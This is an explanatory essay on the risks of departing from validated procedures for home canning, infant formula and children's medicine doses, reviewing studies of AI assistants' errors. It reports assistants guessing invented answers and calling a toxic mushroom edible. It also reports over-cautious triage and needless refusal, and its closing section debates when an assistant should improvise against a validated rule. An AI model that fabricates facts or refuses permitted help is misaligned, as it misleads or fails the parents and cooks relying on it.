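A homemade formula can harm a baby even if the parent measures everything exactly, because the recipe may lack something babies need. *Vitamin D–Deficient Rickets and Severe Hypocalcemia in Infants Fed Homemade Alkaline Diet Formula*, a 2021 CDC report, describes three infants in three states who had dangerously low calcium and rickets, a disease that softens the bones. The FDA advised parents against homemade formula the same year, after learning that babies had been hospitalized with low calcium.

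Neither kind of report shows how often changing the procedure causes harm. Nobody knows how many parents stretch formula with a little extra water, or how many of their babies go hungry but come to no other harm. The size of the change matters more with diluted formula than with botulism, because one slightly weak bottle is unlikely to hurt a healthy baby but a day of half-strength bottles might.

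### Medicine overdoses

Wrong units have put children in hospital. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit that collects reports of medication errors, described a child whose doctor prescribed 6 mL of acetaminophen with codeine. The pharmacy copied the dose incorrectly and wrote 6 teaspoons on the label, five times as much, and the child needed hospital treatment for breathing trouble. Parents could follow that label exactly and still give an overdose. An AI assistant can introduce the same error when it converts a dose between units.

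Giving the wrong product can be as dangerous as using the wrong unit, as the old mix-ups between infant drops and children's syrup showed. In *Therapeutic Misadventures with Acetaminophen*, Heubi, Barbacci and Zimmerman (1998) reviewed 47 children with liver damage after repeated doses. About half had received products meant for adults, and about half died. That death rate applies only to children who were ill enough for doctors to report their cases.

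Records from American poison centres give a better idea of the overall risk. In *Out-of-Hospital Medication Errors Among Young Children in the United States, 2002–2012*, Smith, Spiller and colleagues (2014) counted 696,937 children under six affected by such errors, or about 63,000 a year. The errors involved all kinds of medicine, and 25 of the children died, or about one in 28,000. Since many parents never call a poison centre about a small error, the true death rate is probably lower. Most dosing errors do no lasting harm, but parents make so many that a few children die.

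### How often does bad canning make people ill?

Botulism figures in the United States are unusually complete. Public health agencies are the only source of antitoxin there, so they learn of almost every recognised case, according to CDC's *National Botulism Surveillance*. The figures can still miss mild or misdiagnosed illness.

Sobel, Tucker and colleagues (2004), in *Foodborne Botulism in the United States, 1990–2000*, counted 47 outbreaks or single cases of botulism from home-canned food outside Alaska, affecting 70 people. Fourteen of them got it from asparagus and one from potatoes. For 2001 to 2017, Lúquez, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Foodborne Botulism Outbreaks in the United States, 2001–2017*, attribute 94 of 326 confirmed cases to home-canned food. Both periods average about six people a year. Since then, yearly totals of foodborne cases from all foods have ranged from 9,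 in CDC's *National Botulism Surveillance Summary, 2020*, to 22, in CDC's *National Botulism Surveillance Summary, 2021*, with at least five of the 22 linked to home-canned food.

Other countries have different patterns because people preserve different foods. *Botulism in Italy, 1986 to 2015* reports that homemade canned food caused 95 of the 118 incidents with a laboratory-confirmed source. Mushrooms in oil were the most common vegetable source. Oil keeps air out without making the food acidic, and the bacterium grows well in those conditions.

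Six cases a year means little without the number of people who take the risk. Several surveys have tried to measure this, and they define an unsafe method differently:

- A national survey in 2005, which Date and colleagues cite, found that up to 57.5% of home canners used unsafe methods for low-acid vegetables, such as a boiling-water canner or an oven.
- Anding, in *Assessment of Canning Practices*, surveyed people who attended food preservation workshops. Of 148 who had canned food in the past year, 90 (61%) had used at least one unsafe method, and about a quarter of the recent canners had adapted a recipe.
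- Montana State University's *2024 Montana Food Preservation Survey Report* (2024) found that 31.8% of 302 respondents used methods that research has shown to be unsafe. Its list includes sealing jars with wax and canning with aspirin, but not vegetables in boiling water. Between 44% and 64% of each group of respondents adapted or improvised recipes.
- University of Idaho Extension cites a national figure of 11.5% for 2023. This is a share of all respondents, only half of whom preserved any food at all.

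People who attend workshops or answer an extension service's survey are probably more interested in safe canning than most, so the Texas and Montana figures may understate how common unsafe methods are among canners in general. Even the lowest estimates imply that millions of Americans use unsafe methods.

About one in five of the 110 million or so American households canned food in 2004, and 65% of those canned vegetables, which makes about 14 million households. If 57.5% of them used an unsafe method, about 8 million households took the risk each year, and five or six people fell ill. That gives a rough risk of one case per 1.5 million households a year. Some of these households may have canned only tomatoes or pickles, so the true risk could easily be ten times higher, or one in 150,000.

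By these figures, most people who can beans in boiling water will never get ill from it. The average risk of a toxic jar is far below the one in 10,000 used as an example for the grandmother's beans, unless households throw away or reheat nearly all the toxic jars. Many probably do, since only 12% of home canners in the 2005 survey served their food without reheating it.

However, a national average can hide large differences between kitchens. Half the tested jars in the 2008 Ohio batch were toxic, and a cook can't tell whether this year's beans carry as many spores as the beans in that batch did.

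### Do the outbreaks show that the departures were to blame?

Investigators look for a mistake once somebody is ill, and they will usually find one when most canners make mistakes. The Ohio potluck, the 2008 beans, the asparagus, the peas and the cactus all involved an unsafe method. If 57.5% of canners used unsafe methods and those methods carried no extra risk, the chance that all five outbreaks would involve one is 0.575^5, or about 6%. That is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence that unsafe methods add risk, and it is probably weaker than the 6% implies, because health officials may be more likely to publish an outbreak that has a clear lesson.

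A proper comparison would need the number of cases among people who followed a tested procedure, and the national totals don't count those cases separately. The case against boiling beans therefore rests mainly on laboratory work. Researchers have measured how many spores survive at 100 °C, and the outbreaks confirm that the survivors can make toxin in a real pantry. Neither kind of evidence would be as convincing alone, because the danger measured in the laboratory might never arise in practice and the outbreaks might have had some other cause.

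### What a clean record can rule out

In Food Safety News' *OSU Extension botulism outbreak a somber reminder about canning safely* (2015), an extension educator interviewed after the Ohio outbreak asked about people who water-bath their beans, "if they've done it that way successfully for years, why would they change?" Their experience is some evidence that the method is safe, and a simple formula shows how much.

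Suppose each batch has the same chance p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that n batches are harmless is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this equal to 5% and solve for p. For a rare harm, the answer is very close to 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 harmless batches, the risk could still be as high as 3/300, or 1% a batch. At that risk, about one cook in 20 would get through 300 batches without causing harm.

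The true risk after 300 good batches is probably well below the 1% limit and may be zero. But 300 batches are too few to distinguish a method that never fails from one that fails once in 500 batches. Ruling out a risk of one in a million this way would take three million harmless batches.

Jars from the same batch share the same vegetables, soil and heating, so they tend to fail together, as the Ohio jars did. The grandmother's 5,000 jars would give a lower limit than 300 batches do, 0.06%, but only if every jar were independent. If she processed seven at a time, she had about 700 batches, which gives a limit of 0.4%, or one in 230. But one jar can fail when others from its batch don't. The Washington family had eaten other jars of green beans from the batch that later made them ill.

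Family records also make a method look safer than it is, because households that lost somebody to botulism stop using it and the lucky ones teach it to their children. The Fresno cook's method had presumably worked for the people who taught it to her, and it worked for her too until 2024.

A parent's experience is an even weaker guide with formula. *Cronobacter* infection is so rare that raising three healthy children on formula mixed with lukewarm water teaches a parent almost nothing about the risk. Experience does teach parents a good deal about dilution, because a badly diluted feed affects every baby who drinks enough of it. How useful experience is depends on how often the mistake causes visible harm.

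Laboratories avoid the limits of the rule of three by making failure likely. The USDA team of the 1940s injected spores into its test jars, so testing a few dozen jars could reveal a weakness that a family might not discover in several lifetimes.

### Harm that correct preparation would not have prevented

Some people have followed their instructions and still come to harm. In 2007, ten people developed botulism from commercially canned chili sauce. Lúquez and colleagues report that the factory had badly maintained heating vessels, faulty alarm lights and miscalibrated temperature sensors. Boiling the sauce before eating it would probably have prevented the illness, but people don't expect to need that precaution with food from a shop.

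In February 2022, the FDA announced an investigation into *Cronobacter* infections in babies who had drunk powdered formula from an Abbott factory in Sturgis, Michigan. The investigation eventually included four babies, all of whom were hospitalized. Two died, and the infection may have contributed to both deaths. Inspectors found *Cronobacter* in the factory, but those strains did not match the ones from the two patients whose bacteria were available for genetic sequencing, so the source remained unproven.

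Hot water was an extra precaution for higher-risk infants, so "correct preparation" in 2022 could mean mixing a bottle with the right concentration of nutrients but without a step that killed bacteria.

Even hot water would have made little difference in the next major outbreak. In November 2025, American health officials traced a cluster of infant botulism to powdered formula from ByHeart, which recalled all its products. By mid-December, officials had counted 51 confirmed or suspected cases in 19 states. All the babies had been hospitalized, and none had died.

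Adults usually get botulism from toxin already in the food, as at the Ohio potluck, but a baby can get infant botulism by swallowing the spores, which germinate in the gut and make toxin there. If the canning formula holds at 70 °C, far outside the range it was designed for, killing 90% of these spores (a 1-log reduction) would take about 19 days.

An outbreak like this is also hard to spot early. The CDC recorded 181 cases of infant botulism in 2021, a record at the time, and connected none of them to an outbreak. A few extra cases from a contaminated product would not stand out until somebody noticed that the babies had drunk the same brand.

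Another outbreak followed within months. In June 2026, *New infant botulism outbreak linked to imported organic powdered formula* (Beach, 2026) reported cases linked to Nara Organics formula, which Target shops and websites had sold. By July, officials had found another patient, and every sick baby had drunk the same brand, according to *Another patient identified in outbreak of infant botulism* (Beach, 2026).

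A parent with one of these tins could have measured the powder correctly, used water at 70 °C and fed the baby at once, but none of those steps was validated against botulinum spores. The useful step was to check the brand and batch number against the recall notice and stop using the tin. An assistant that answers a mixing question from a stored copy of the label would miss the recall, because the label was printed before it.

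## How well do AI assistants handle these tasks?

No published study seems to have compared AI assistants' answers about canning times or mixing infant formula with the validated procedures. Such a study would be cheap, because the USDA tables and the formula labels supply the correct answers. For now, the evidence comes from related tasks, such as paperwork for food businesses, drug doses and general health questions.

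Most of the detailed tests used models from 2024 or 2025. Newer models are considerably stronger, so their error rates are probably lower than those in the tests. The tests are more useful for identifying which kinds of questions cause errors.

### Food safety

The closest tests on food come from University of Idaho Extension. In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (2026), Verburg-Hamlett graded three documents that ChatGPT wrote for food businesses. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. She gave it one prompt per document, divided each answer into sections, and scored each section from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). A questionnaire for ingredient suppliers scored 82.1%, a pest-control programme 86.1% and an internal audit policy 97.7%.

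These averages don't show how serious individual mistakes were. The pest-control programme put rodent bait stations inside the food plant, where only live traps belong. Verburg-Hamlett counted this among the "critical inaccuracies" in its monitoring rules, but the section still got half marks because much of the rest was sound. Canning instructions graded this way could score 90% for the right jars, headspace and storage advice, even if they gave a processing time for boiling water instead of pressure canning. A useful canning test would have to fail any answer that missed a critical limit, however good the rest was.

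Verburg-Hamlett's earlier bulletin, *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (2024), covered three other business tasks, including a hazard analysis for raw milk. Some answers were promising and others fell well short. She concluded that chatbots save time but a trained professional should check their drafts. Home canners rarely have a professional to ask, and if they have a tested recipe to check the draft against, they don't need the draft.

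Research on infant feeding has also not covered instructions for mixing formula. *In the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kkirgia, Magklara and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with established information on breastfeeding. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 44 questions that parents might ask about vitamin D deficiency. A chatbot could do well in both studies and still tell a parent using German formula to add the number of scoops meant for an American product.

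### Recent tests on medicine

Researchers have tested assistants far more on medicine. In the NOHARM study, physicians and computer scientists from Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a benchmark that 29 physicians wrote. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that the best model, GPT 5.5, gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 8.9% of cases, and the worst, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, did so in 24.5%.

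Klaus and MacCarthy take these figures as a warning about the advice the public receives. The figures may overstate the risk of a simple household question, since reading a dose off a label is easier than managing a clinical case, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT 5.5. Still, an error rate of nearly one in ten for a 2026 model is too high to assume that progress has solved the problem. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes another test, in which a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots were "highly problematic".

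Two reports from autumn 2026 deal with medication doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) covers research by Doximity, a company that makes AI tools for clinicians. Doximity found that its own dose-checking tool outperformed general models, which it described as full of errors. The company has an interest in that result, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

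The other report suggests that specialised tools aren't necessarily safe either. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a University of Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions. The errors included a dangerously high dose and misread research. These examples don't establish how often the tool is wrong, but they show that a tool built for professionals can make mistakes a parent would have little chance of catching.

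### Checking somebody else's dose

Parents may also come to an assistant with a dose they have already worked out. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025) tested a similar task with 60 invented paediatric cases. Half contained a single error in the dose, the frequency or the choice of drug, and the other half contained none. In August 2025 the researchers gave each case to four assistants and asked whether it included a medication error. The results in English were:

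| Assistant | Errors found, out of 30 | False alarms, out of 30 correct cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 29 | 7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 8 | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 11 | 76.7% |

(The paper also gives the number of errors found for Gemini as 29, but only 27 fits Gemini's total of 46 correct answers.) Copilot beat GPT-5 by only three cases, and Microsoft had upgraded Copilot to GPT-5 that month, so the difference may well be due to chance.

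False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in ordinary use than the table suggests, because half the test cases contained an error. If only 10 out of 100 parents brought a wrong dose, GPT-5 would correctly warn 9 of them and wrongly warn about 24 of the other 90. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false, and parents might start to ignore them.

When the researchers repeated the test two weeks later, GPT-5 gave the same answer in 86.6% of the English cases and Gemini in 70%, so a parent who asks again to make sure could get the opposite answer. GPT-5 was less accurate in Arabic, at 75.0%.

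Each case had complete information and at most one mistake. The paper cites a study by Ong and colleagues that put several errors into each case. In that study, accuracy ranged from 16% for a Gemini Flash model to 51% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Arithmetic compared with judgement

Assistants have done best when the question supplies every number they need. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) reports a test from the summer of 2024 in which 101 children's nurses and three models did nine dose calculations. GPT-4o and Claude got all nine right, and the nurses averaged 93%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, got six right and gave too low a dose in the other three.

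One question concerned a 10 kg child whose doctor had ordered 10 mg/kg of dipyrone, a painkiller, from a bottle containing 1.25 g per 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL. Answering did not require working out the right dose per kilogram, finding out the child's weight or checking whether the drug was suitable. A parent with a feverish toddler may need help with all three.

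GPT-4o scored 100% on Levin and colleagues' calculations but 76.7% on the error-spotting cases a year later. The perfect score came from nine questions, which are too few to establish a low error rate. A model that got 28% of such questions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering all nine correctly.

The task is harder with real patients. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) used the records of 100 elderly hospital patients who were each on at least five drugs. In October 2024, pharmacists in Leipzig asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Scite, a tool that searches research papers, whether each patient's doses needed adjusting for kidney function. They asked every question in English and German and repeated both versions eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers.

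Answer quality fell as kidney function worsened for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite, and Scite's also fell as the number of drugs rose. The trends were modest, with kidney function accounting for only about 5% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores (correlation 0.215). Scores also reflected references and disclaimers, so ChatGPT's typical 76% in English does not mean that 24% of its doses were wrong. On average, the researchers rated the possible harm as mild at worst, but it rose with the severity of the kidney disease, so the answers were riskiest for the patients least able to tolerate a wrong dose. Children with kidney disease may face a similar risk, but the study included none.

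### When members of the public ask the questions

In all of these tests, a researcher or clinician wrote the question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial from Oxford by Bean, Payne and colleagues, had members of the public write the questions instead. The 1,298 British participants each received one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were facing the problem at home. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search.

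| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than the people with chatbots, and about as good at choosing what to do.

Some of the loss came before the model answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never added more. Some also came after the model answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but only 34% of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users often failed to pick out the right ones. Two users described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency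 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and may have left out details that a real patient would mention. Dosing and canning are also easier to ask about than an unexplained headache, because the assistant needs only a few specific facts and can request them one at a time. But the trial is good evidence that a model's score on complete questions overstates how much it helps people. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with users simulated by another model. The simulated users got better results, which were only weakly related to those of real people. A test of canning advice would therefore need real cooks, who may not know that their altitude matters.

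### How answers go wrong

An assistant that lacks a figure may invent one. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions instead of admitting that they don't know. Its rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + admissions of not knowing)

Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). It had earlier reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

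A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all answers are wrong. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, 5.9% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers only 60% correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest is wrong 1.6% of the time, though it also leaves the user without an answer 38% of the time. (The 90% and 60% are illustrative.)

The processing time for green beans is on hundreds of web pages, so a current model probably knows it. Guessing is more dangerous when someone asks how long to can their family's pumpkin soup, because nobody has measured the time needed and any specific answer would be made up. Artificial Analysis tests general knowledge, not canning, but the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that the choice of assistant could matter a great deal for such questions.

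Blending tested and untested recipes is harder to detect because every number in the answer can come from a real recipe. The tested salsa uses 2.33 tablespoons of bottled lemon juice per cup of peppers and onions, so three cups need 7 tablespoons. If an assistant keeps the 7 tablespoons and the official processing time but uses the six cups of peppers and onions from a popular blog's recipe, the acid per cup falls by half. A user who checks the lemon juice and the time against the official recipe will find both match. Food writers have complained about blended recipes, but no study seems to have measured how often assistants blend canning recipes.

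Sometimes the question itself contains the mistake. A cook who asks how many hours to boil jars of green beans has assumed that boiling works, and an assistant that only supplies a number leaves the unsafe plan uncorrected. The error-spotting test gives some idea of how often a model might miss such a mistake. GPT-5 missed 3 of the 30 errors and GPT-4o missed 8, even though the prompt told them to look for one. The cook's question includes no such instruction, so assistants may miss its mistake more often.

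Other answers go wrong because the assistant doesn't ask for a missing fact. Gupta, Kahlun and colleagues, in *Accuracy, appropriateness, and readability of ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5*, put 23 common questions from parents to the two models in April 2024, and two emergency paediatricians graded the answers. They rated about nine in ten of the standard answers accurate, but both models did worse on doses of non-prescription medicines. The researchers had deliberately left out the child's weight, and the models answered without asking for it. ChatGPT-4 wrote nearly 400 words when asked how much Tylenol to give a feverish six-month-old, and neither physician rated the answer accurate.

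Simplifying an answer can introduce errors. After each reply, Gupta and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to make it easier to understand. Both physicians accepted its first answer about ibuprofen for a four-month-old but rejected the simplified one. Shortening may have removed a condition that made the original safe. A canning answer could become unsafe in the same way if simplifying it removed the line about altitude.

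### Needless refusal

An assistant can avoid most of these errors by declining to answer, but then it doesn't help people it could have helped. Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants needlessly refuse questions about canning, formula or children's doses. The closest figures are on excessive caution about seeing a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home, and too little in 51.6% of clear emergencies.

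ChatGPT Health was therefore too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. Making it more cautious in every case would catch more emergencies but send even more people to a doctor unnecessarily. The exact percentages are open to dispute. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the failure comes from how researchers set the questions.

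For food, *Cooking Up Risks* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called FoodGuardBench. It mainly tests malicious requests, so it provides little evidence of how well assistants handle honest cooks' questions. However, general-purpose safety filters let through 96.25% of its ordinary questions on average.

Telling a parent to "ask your pharmacist" is less helpful when the pharmacy has closed. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening.

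Warnings can also reduce trust when the risk is low. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), 191 American caregivers rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about childhood infections. Medical disclaimers made them trust the answer more when the situation was risky and less when it was not. Usefulness affected their satisfaction most, and many complained that answers were too long. The caregivers judged how accurate the answers seemed, not whether they were correct, so the study can help an assistant decide how to present a dose but not which dose to recommend.

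### Documented incidents

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury, the bromide poisoning of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online, and used it for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later hallucinated. He recovered after treatment.

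His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what he asked ChatGPT or what it told him. When they put a similar question to an older version, GPT-3.5, it listed bromide as a substitute for chloride. It said that context matters but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer could be correct or lead to poisoning, depending on the purpose. The case shows that a plausible substitution can lead to serious harm when the assistant doesn't establish the purpose. One case is not enough to tell how often this happens or whether current models would give the same answer.

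The Guardian's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas* (2023) describes a bot from Pak'nSave, a New Zealand supermarket chain, that turned customers' leftovers into recipes. When some customers entered household chemicals to see what would happen, it suggested a drink containing bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. There were no reports that anybody made it. The bot evidently lacked a reliable check that its ingredients were food. But these customers were testing it and would have recognised the danger, unlike a cook who gets a plausible but inadequate processing time for home-canned beans.

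Honest users can get dangerous advice too. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group* reports that Meta added a bot called FungiFriend to a group of 13,500 people, many of them beginners wanting help identifying what they had picked. A member asked it how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*, a mushroom that accumulates arsenic and has killed at least one person. FungiFriend called it "edible but rare" and suggested frying it in butter, among other methods. People once thought the species was edible, so the bot may have repeated outdated advice. It also accepted the question's assumption that the mushroom was fit to cook. Nobody reported eating one, and the member may have been testing the bot.

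The incident closest to home canning is also the least certain. According to Basic Tutorials' *Google Gemini AI almost poisons its user*, a Reddit user asked Gemini how to marinate garlic in olive oil without heating it and got a recipe that could have poisoned them. Garlic in oil can cause botulism in the same way as the Italian mushrooms in oil, but the account comes from one anonymous user and nobody has verified it.

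None of these incidents involves a canning time, infant formula or a child's medicine dose, but that is only slightly reassuring. Most wrong answers on these tasks would hurt nobody and go unnoticed. If somebody did fall ill, investigators would learn of the assistant's role only if they asked where the instructions came from.

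## Would an assistant do better by using its own judgement?

The error rates of current assistants are a weak basis for a lasting policy of deference, because newer models will probably make fewer mistakes. Suppose an assistant reasons as well as a good food scientist or pharmacist. Should it still give the validated procedure when it judges a quicker or cheaper one to be better?

### What reasoning can miss

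Bitter cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that contains compounds that release cyanide. More than 600 million people eat it as a staple, according to *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, used its preparation to argue for trusting procedures that one doesn't understand, in a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

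Boiling cassava roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent the vomiting caused by acute poisoning, but it would leave enough poison to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis years later. Henrich imagines a mother who concludes that the procedure exists to remove the bitterness. She drops the steps that don't affect the taste, and for years everything seems fine. Henrich calls such steps causally opaque because the people who carry them out can't readily infer what each one does or how it depends on the others.

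Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans follow all these steps without understanding what they do. The early steps have obvious effects on taste and sickness. When they asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the primary research, about the two-day wait, she replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture. The Tukanoans may therefore keep that step for the flavour and get the safety by accident, although they may also have acquired the taste because of the custom. This weakens Henrich's explanation of why people follow the tradition, but it doesn't make skipping the wait any safer. Home canners don't have a similar reason to complete the full processing time, since the last minutes under pressure don't make beans taste better.

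A field experiment in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, tested what happens when people shorten the process. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling studied villages with konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses the legs. After a new highway brought traders in 1975, women there had begun to soak cassava for only one or two nights. The researchers had two local women prepare roots using three of these shortcuts, and analysed 15 samples of flour from each. The safe level is 10 mg of cyanide equivalents per kilogram.

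| Shortcut | Soaking | Drying | Cyanide equivalents left (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole roots | 1 night | 4 days | 115 |
| Roots pounded into small pieces | 1 night | 5 hours | 26 |
| Roots pounded into small pieces | 2 nights | 8 hours | 185 |

The researchers had expected longer soaking and drying to leave less poison, but for the pounded roots, the extra night of soaking left seven times as much. This may be because roots soaked for two nights were soft and dried quickly, and the reaction that breaks down the poison stopped once the moisture fell too low. The tougher roots stayed damp, so the reaction continued. This explanation is more likely than an existing difference between the roots, because the researchers had divided them into two piles at random.

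An assistant asked to choose between these two shortcuts would probably have recommended the longer soak, for sensible reasons. Banea and colleagues could reliably estimate the danger of other shortcuts from a careful description only after they had measured the flour and understood the chemistry.

Their advice for the region was "Stick to grandmother's methods". The same advice would be bad for boiling beans, because the evidence is different. In a neighbouring region, all 20 women interviewed soaked their cassava for at least four nights, and nobody had reported an outbreak of konzo. Konzo can also be common enough for a community to notice. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* gives a reported prevalence of up to 20% in certain villages, whereas a family could boil beans for generations without seeing a case of botulism.

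Medicine has the same need for measurement. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) distinguishes choosing a treatment from producing a reply. Doctors choose treatments using trials and observations of patients. A model trained to imitate text can repeat such evidence if somebody has written it down, but imitation alone can't replace a missing trial.

### A decision rule

Missing a measurement doesn't always make improvising wrong, because people take small risks for good reasons. An assistant should improvise only if the benefit exceeds the added chance of harm times the cost of that harm:

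B > Δp × C

B is how much better the improvised version is for the user than the best validated alternative. Δp is the added chance of serious harm, and C is how bad that harm would be, in the same units as B. For the owner of the green beans, freezing would also preserve the winter's supply, so B is only the advantage of having jars on a shelf instead of bags in a freezer.

Suppose that a serious harm is 10,000 times as large as the benefit of changing a procedure. Suppose also that the assistant wrongly judges 1% of changes to be safe, and that 5% of those mistakes seriously hurt somebody. The added chance of serious harm is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, so the expected loss is 10,000 ÷ 2,000, or five times the benefit. The assistant should defer in this case, even though it judges 99% of changes correctly.

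The answer depends on the numbers. The figures below are illustrative except the risk in the last row, which is the higher of the two rough estimates for American households that use unsafe methods to can low-acid vegetables.

| Case | Changes misjudged | Mistakes that cause harm | Cost of harm ÷ benefit | Expected loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% | 5% | 10,000 | 5 |
| Less accurate assistant | 10% | 5% | 10,000 | 50 |
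| More accurate assistant | 0.1% | 5% | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Change matters more to the user | 1% | 5% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Worst outcome is a wasted meal | 1% | 5% | 10 | 0.005 |
| Beans canned in boiling water for a year | 100% | 1 in 150,000 | 10,000 | 0.07 |

Improvising is better wherever the last column is below 1. It is better by a wide margin in ordinary cooking, where a bad guess only spoils a dinner, so an assistant that deferred to a validated procedure for every recipe would be much less useful without being any safer.

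With the starting costs, an assistant would have to misjudge fewer than 0.2% of changes to break even. To show that it does, by the rule of three, it would have to judge about 1,500 changes without a mistake. For canning, somebody would have to test each of those changes with sensors in real jars.

Uncertainty about the error rate is another reason to defer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the assistant misjudges 0.1% of changes, and a 10% chance that it misjudges 5%. The average error rate is then 0.59%, which makes the expected loss from improvising about three times the gain. The assistant should therefore defer even though it is probably accurate enough to improvise.

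The arithmetic in the last row favours taking the risk even for boiling beans, a method known to be inadequate. One reason is that 10,000 times the benefit is probably too low a figure for the cost of botulism. American government agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, and about 5% of confirmed patients die, so the deaths alone put the cost of a case at around $500,000. If a shelf of jars is worth $5 a year more to the household than a freezer full of bags, the cost is 100,000 times the benefit, and the expected loss is about two-thirds of the gain. Counting the weeks that some survivors spend on a ventilator could make the loss and the gain about equal. At the lower estimate of one case per 1.5 million households, boiling would still be worth the risk.

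The expected loss from boiled beans is therefore smaller than the warnings suggest, and the case for deferring depends partly on how little the user gives up by freezing them instead. The average risk also includes the many households that reheat their canned food, so the risk is higher for someone who plans to use it unheated in a potato salad. The guests who eat that salad also take the risk without getting the $5. An assistant can recommend freezing without settling how large the risk is or who bears it.

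A widely used assistant can give the same answer to many households. This multiplies gains and losses alike, so their ratio stays the same, but the harm becomes more concentrated. Suppose 10,000 households ask about the same change. With the starting figures, about five come to harm on average. If each household consulted a different adviser, and the advisers made mistakes independently, the number harmed would almost always be ten or fewer. If all the households get the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none comes to harm and a 1% chance that about 500 do. A developer that wants to avoid disasters as well as keep the average low therefore has an additional reason to be careful.

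### Where rules go wrong

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles the answer in advance, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves somebody to judge each case. A speed limit slows drivers who would have been safe going faster on an empty road and lets others drive too fast in fog. The set canning time for a quart of beans has both faults, since it overcooks many jars and can't protect a cook who packs one too tightly.

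The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more than standards to write but less to apply, so a rule is a better investment when the same situation keeps recurring. Canning green beans is such a situation, and canners have relied on one laboratory study for 80 years. Nobody will pay for a similar study of one family's soup, so the argument for rules is much weaker in that case.

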